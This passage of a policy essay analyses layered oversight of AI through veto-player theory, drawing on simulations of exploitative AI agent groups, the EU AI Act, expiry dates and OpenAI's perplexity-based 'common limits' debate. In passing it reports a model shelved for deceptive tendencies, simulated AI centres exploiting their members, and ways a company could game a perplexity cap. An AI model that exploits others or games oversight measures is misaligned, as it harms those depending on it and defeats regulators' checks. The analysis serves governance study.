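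The argument about delay also applies better to refusals based on a model's capabilities than to those based on its behavior. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because of what the model could do, and other developers will presumably build models that can do the same. A single developer can only postpone a capability that others are close to reaching. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, including its deceptive tendencies. A developer can keep a particular defective model like this from the public for good, although a rival's equally capable model might have similar faults.

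### Can the threat of leaving restrain an overseer?

A single participant can also refuse by leaving. An agent's owner might move to another host, or a shop might leave a platform, because the operator has abused its position. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) studied this kind of refusal in *The Delegation Dilemma*, using a mathematical model and simulations in which AI agents formed groups under leaders, which they call centres.

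An agent that stays alone loses 1 each round. A group of *m* agents splits a single loss of 1, so each member loses 1/*m*, but everyone except the centre also loses 0.6 by giving up control. Joining is therefore worthwhile only in groups of at least three. The centre can exploit any member by taking 0.4 from it each round. Members commit for five rounds at a time, and an exploited member leaves at the end of that term.

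When a member leaves, the centre's own share of the cost rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1), an increase of 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)). In a group of seven this is about 0.024 a round, and in a group of 14 only about 0.005. The game continues after each round with a probability of 0.99. If nobody replaces the departing member, exploitation does not pay when

0.99<sup>5</sup> / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ 0.4 × (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>),

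which holds for groups of up to seven. In larger groups, each member matters too little for its departure to deter the centre. Thirty agents would need at least five centres if every agent were to belong to a group small enough to keep its centre honest.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran five matched pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. In each pair, all the agents began under a single centre in one simulation and alone in the other. Each simulation lasted 20 terms. The researchers called a term polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven members.

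All ten simulations became polycentric at some point, and 117 of the 200 terms were polycentric. But the groups grew, some to as many as 14 members, rather than settling at a safe size. Their centres then exploited them, members left and new groups formed. After the first term, centres were exploiting members 53% of the time in the simulations that began with one centre and 42% of the time in the others. Centres took about 92% of the gains from cooperation when the agents began alone. When the agents began under one centre, the other members ended up slightly worse off on average than if they had never joined a group.

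Leaving failed to restrain the centres, largely because the centres could find replacements. Agents that had left could also return later. The researchers also gave 1,988 of the centres' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model. Sol began new exploitation in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly emphasised that others would replace the members who left, while Luna's emphasised the higher costs. These explanations may not reveal what produced the decisions. With only five independent pairs, the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

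The simulations are relevant to lone refusals by customers and platforms. A deployer that leaves a careless model host puts little pressure on it if another customer replaces that deployer the next day. Having several hosts is not enough either, since the simulations often had several centres and most still exploited their members.

The rules stayed the same from the first round to the last, and the agents could not propose or veto a ban on exploitation, so the results are not evidence about how fast limits can be added. A test of Tsebelis's prediction would have to let the agents change the rules, vary how many of them must agree, and count the rounds until a limit took effect.

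## How could layered oversight tighten quickly without blocking too much?

One layer can refuse quickly, but its refusal may not last, and agents may find a way around it. Several bodies have to agree on a common rule before it can apply to everyone. Governments have long looked for ways to combine speed with broad coverage, and some of their methods already appear in AI law.

### One authority for urgent matters

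The simplest method is to let a single body make urgent decisions. In the example with veto players at 3, 6 and 9 and a current rule of 2, the three together could raise the rule no higher than 4, but the player at 6 could move it straight to 6 if it decided alone.

American monetary policy works like this. Changing a tax takes agreement from the House, the Senate and the President, but a Federal Reserve committee sets interest rates by majority vote. When the pandemic hit in March 2020, the committee cut rates by half a point on March 3 and by a full point on March 15, both outside its regular schedule. Congress also moved unusually fast, but its main relief law came only on March 27.

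The same committee was slow to act a year later. Annual inflation reached 5% in May 2021, above the 2% target, but the committee thought the rise was temporary and did not raise interest rates until March 2022. A single authority over AI agents could also have all the power it needs to act quickly, yet act late because it misjudges the danger.

The main objection is that a single authority can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. If a successor at 1 replaces the player at 6, the rule drops to 1 and nobody can prevent it. Tsebelis notes that political scientists tend to want governments that can adapt, while economists often want governments that can credibly promise to leave the rules alone. A hospital that spends two years fitting its agents to a rule at 6 has reason to side with the economists. Congress gave the Federal Reserve's governors 14-year terms partly to make sudden reversals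 less likely.

Long terms also make a bad authority harder to replace, and a divided legislature can't easily overrule it.

### Making a limit easier to tighten than to loosen

A voting rule can prevent sudden loosening. Suppose any one of the players at 3, 6 and 9 may tighten a limit, but all three must agree to loosen it. The player at 9 would raise the limit to 9 and refuse every proposal to lower it. The strictest player therefore sets the limit alone, and adding a player at 10 would raise it to 10.

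The United Nations Security Council used a rule like this for Iran. In 2015 it agreed to lift its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If any country in the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back by itself.

Britain, France and Germany complained on August 28, 2025. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted on September 19 to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions but could not block the return of the old ones. They called the move legally void and refused to recognise it. A limit that takes effect over a member's objection may still need that member to enforce it.

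Players will also consider where such a rule leads before agreeing to it. The player at 3 is one point from the current rule and would end up six points from the new one, so it would veto the whole arrangement. Dziuda and Loeper's work on irreversible limits suggests that even players who want a limit today might refuse. The Iran rule passed in 2015 because it was part of a bargain that gave Iran relief from sanctions.

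### A stop by one body, followed by a joint review

A less drastic design lets any one body impose an emergency limit but has all of them decide what follows. Suppose the player at 9 sets an emergency limit of 9. The result depends on what happens without an agreement and on how many votes the review requires:

| If the review reaches no decision | All three must agree | Two of the three are enough |
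|---|---|---|
| The limit stays at 9 | 9 | 6 |
| The limit lapses to 2 | Between 2 and 4 | 6 |

When all three players must agree, who has the power depends on whether the emergency limit stays or lapses once the emergency ends. If it stays, the player at 9 can keep it by refusing every change. If it lapses, only a rule between 2 and 4 can replace it, because the player at 3 prefers the old rule to anything stricter than 4.

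When two votes are enough, the default matters much less. If the players can amend each other's proposals, they end at 6 whatever the default, since the player at 6 can find one ally against anything stricter and another against anything looser. If they can only confirm the emergency limit or let it lapse, the limit of 9 survives by two votes to one, because the player at 6 is three points from 9 and four from 2.

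The EU's AI Act contains a procedure of this kind. If a national authority finds that an AI system is dangerous and the company does not fix it within a short deadline, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country, and must then tell the European Commission and the other EU countries. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months to decide whether every country must act or the first one must lift its ban. One country can therefore start an EU-wide restriction, and its opponents must object to prevent it.

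However, a review may not follow the evidence. Under a similar safeguard clause, five European countries had banned genetically modified crops that the EU had approved. The Commission's scientific advisers saw no new reason for the bans, and in June 2005 the Commission proposed lifting eight of them. The environment ministers rejected the proposals by a qualified majority, so the bans continued, although they were meant to be provisional.

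The binding veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose for research institutions would also be open to appeal. A committee could use it only when a case met a threshold written down beforehand, such as credible evidence of military use or of surveillance aimed at a marginalised group. Scientists would remain free to investigate and publish, and those who objected to a project would be protected from retaliation. Universities could write such vetoes into their contracts and funders could write them into grants, so no treaty would be necessary.

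They compare the idea to the ethics boards that can refuse a medical study, but they want people at risk from a technology to have votes on the committee. A committee that reviews surveillance systems, for instance, would give representatives of the people being watched as much power as the technical experts.

Their case for compulsion rests partly on a model of competition between institutions. Each chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its rivals show an average restraint of *r̄*. With their default values, its payoff is

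0.8(1 − *r*)*r̄* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*².

The first term is the military funding an institution picks up when its rivals turn it down, and the others are the prestige and the cost of restraint. An institution's best level of restraint is *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*r̄*)/1.2, where *r̄* is its rivals' restraint. If every institution reasons this way, they all settle at 0.15. If the rivals raise their restraint to 0.3, the best response falls to 0.05, because there is more military funding to pick up. A veto fixes this in the model only because Sahoo and colleagues assume that everyone obeys it.

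In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the opposite effect. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint spreads between companies without anyone requiring it. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause suggests that competition can also weaken restraint.

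Sahoo and colleagues concede that hostile actors might capture a veto body and that institutions will resist creating one. They call for studies of real veto decisions, which would provide better evidence than the model does.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a limit automatically unless the veto players renew it. This can win over a player that wants the limit now but fears being stuck with it. But supporters have to win the votes again, and any veto player can end the limit by letting it expire.

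In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain new semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The House passed the ban by only 216 votes to 214, and the expiry date helped win support. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House never voted on one, and the ban ended that September.

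Frequent renewals increase this risk. If a limit has a 90% chance of renewal each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting through five renewals. Longer terms require fewer renewals, but a ten-year limit on AI agents could be badly out of date long before it expired.

The drafters can also choose which limit applies after the emergency one expires, and that choice may set the permanent rule. If the emergency limit of 9 lapses to 5 instead of 2, the rule will stay at 5 because the three players can't agree to change it.

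### Updating a law's details without a new law

Legislatures can let officials set the details of a limit and keep the power to block their decisions. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add a use of AI to the high-risk list if it falls within one of eight areas that the Act already covers, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The addition takes effect unless a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects within three months, a period that either institution can extend by another three. Supporters of an addition therefore don't need to win the votes that a new EU law would require.

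The Commission can also change the computing threshold, now 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. It can't add to the list of banned practices, so the ban on "nudifier" systems needed a new law. Adding another use of agents to the high-risk list will change little until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

California gave its officials less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature and the governor still have to enact any change. The definition of a frontier model, for example, may need updating because it covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the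 law.

Delegated powers can also loosen a law. The Commission may remove uses from the high-risk list if it concludes that they no longer pose a significant risk, and opponents would again need the votes to stop it. Officials also answer to voters only indirectly. To address this, the AI Act lets either Parliament or the Council revoke the Commission's power at any time.

### Limits triggered by a measured capability

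Veto players can also agree in advance that a stricter rule will start once AI systems pass a certain test. The player at 3 would refuse a rule at 7 today, but it might agree now to a rule that rises to 7 when agents can break into well-defended networks unaided, because it would then want a stricter rule itself. The players don't have to agree on how soon that will happen, and nobody has to gather votes when it does.

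AI developers already make plans of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons, that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments. OpenAI has paused some training because a new model might have crossed a threshold in the company's framework.

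A trigger for tighter oversight is only as reliable as the test behind it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has warned that evaluations of AI capabilities were not on track for the role that commitments based on such triggers give them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still becoming harder to measure as they improve.

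### OpenAI's yardstick and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. These limits don't depend on knowing which dangerous skill to test for. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his example of such an improvement, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

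On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, widened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

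The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

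Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

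The second drawback he names is that a company could very easily make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

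OpenAI's history supports the point about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level might have let through nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a year's progress would take at most about 1.9 years under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies could improve their models only by other means.

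Companies are also difficult to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same sentence a probability of one in 2<sup>20</sup>. A model that divides the sentence into 10 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while one that divides it into 20 has a perplexity of 2, although it predicts the sentence no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Scoring per character would remove this distortion.

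Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easy it could be to cheat such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude, but not necessarily subtler ones.

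Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit holds. Companies would keep discovering better training methods and could use them all at once if the limit ended or somebody broke it. This is another problem with expiry dates, because capability could jump suddenly when a limit lapses. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, since even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare and the companies could improve a flawed standard later.

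Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. More measures would make cheating harder. But the companies would have to decide whether to stop a model when it crosses the limit on one measure or only when it crosses several, which is the same choice as between joint and single approval.

### Who would hold a veto over each new limit?

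Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if a company did not. Somebody would have to set each limit, and somebody would have to decide when companies had met the conditions for passing it.

Kaplan describes a system in which each company adopts the limits on its own. Each company would then be the only veto player over its own promise and could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If each company also judged for itself whether it had met the milestone, the most optimistic one would go ahead first.

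If the companies had to agree unanimously, the one that wanted the loosest limit would set it. Once the limit was in force, a single company could stop all the others from going beyond it. Their commercial positions would affect how they used these vetoes. A limit just beyond the leading model holds the leader back while its rivals catch up, so a company that is behind has a reason to call for a strict limit and to doubt that anyone has met the milestone, and the leader has a reason to do the opposite.

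An outside body could decide instead, and Larsen and colleagues make their support depend on a reasonable third party. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 does not provide an outside body with binding power. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

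Amodei wants legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and outside evaluators who work within each company with employee-like access. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic can cancel both measures at any time.

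If Congress wrote each limit into a statute, the House, the Senate and the President would all have to agree every time the limit moved. Limits could change faster if Congress passed one law giving an agency the power to set them and confirm milestones. The law could forbid companies to exceed a limit until the agency had confirmed their safeguards, so that a slow or undecided agency would hold development back.

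### What quick tightening would cost

Any body that can stop a dangerous system quickly will sometimes stop a useful one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept this tradeoff. They want to cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and would rather count some harmless work towards the cap than miss work that speeds up progress. But they reject the simplest definition, counting everything a company does, because it would also restrict safety research and outsiders' access to models.

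How long a wrongful block lasts matters more than how often one happens. If a useful system provides 1 unit of value a month, wrongly stopping it for three months loses 3 units, and wrongly banning it for ten years loses 120. Twenty of the short stops would lose 60 units, half as much as the one ban. This favours letting many bodies stop a system briefly but only a few ban it permanently.

An old limit can survive even when no one can veto its repeal. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise of sonic booms. Because the rule limited speed rather than noise, it also banned supersonic flights quiet enough to bother nobody. The agency could have rewritten the rule without Congress, but it was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered its repeal. A limit on perplexity could outlast its usefulness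 in the same way if perplexity stopped tracking danger. An expiry date would at least force someone to review it.

Frequent changes also make it harder for companies and their customers to plan. A developer that knows what would trigger a stop of up to 90 days, and who would review it, can prepare for one more easily than for a permanent rule that an authority may rewrite at any time. Keeping the quick power temporary therefore preserves more of the credible commitment that economists value.

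Capture is hardest to prevent when any one body can say no. Suppose there are eight such bodies, each with an independent 5% chance of falling under the influence of a company that wants to keep a rival's agent off the market. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 34%.

To get its own dangerous agent approved, a company would have to capture all eight, which is practically impossible on the same assumption. With a single authority, one capture is enough for either purpose. Many separate vetoes therefore protect the public well against corrupt approvals but poorly against corrupt refusals. Having a different body review each stop would remedy this. Under the AI Act, for example, one country can ban a system, and the Commission settles disputes. A company that had captured a national authority would then gain only a few months' advantage over its rival, unless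 it had also captured the Commission or nobody objected to the ban.
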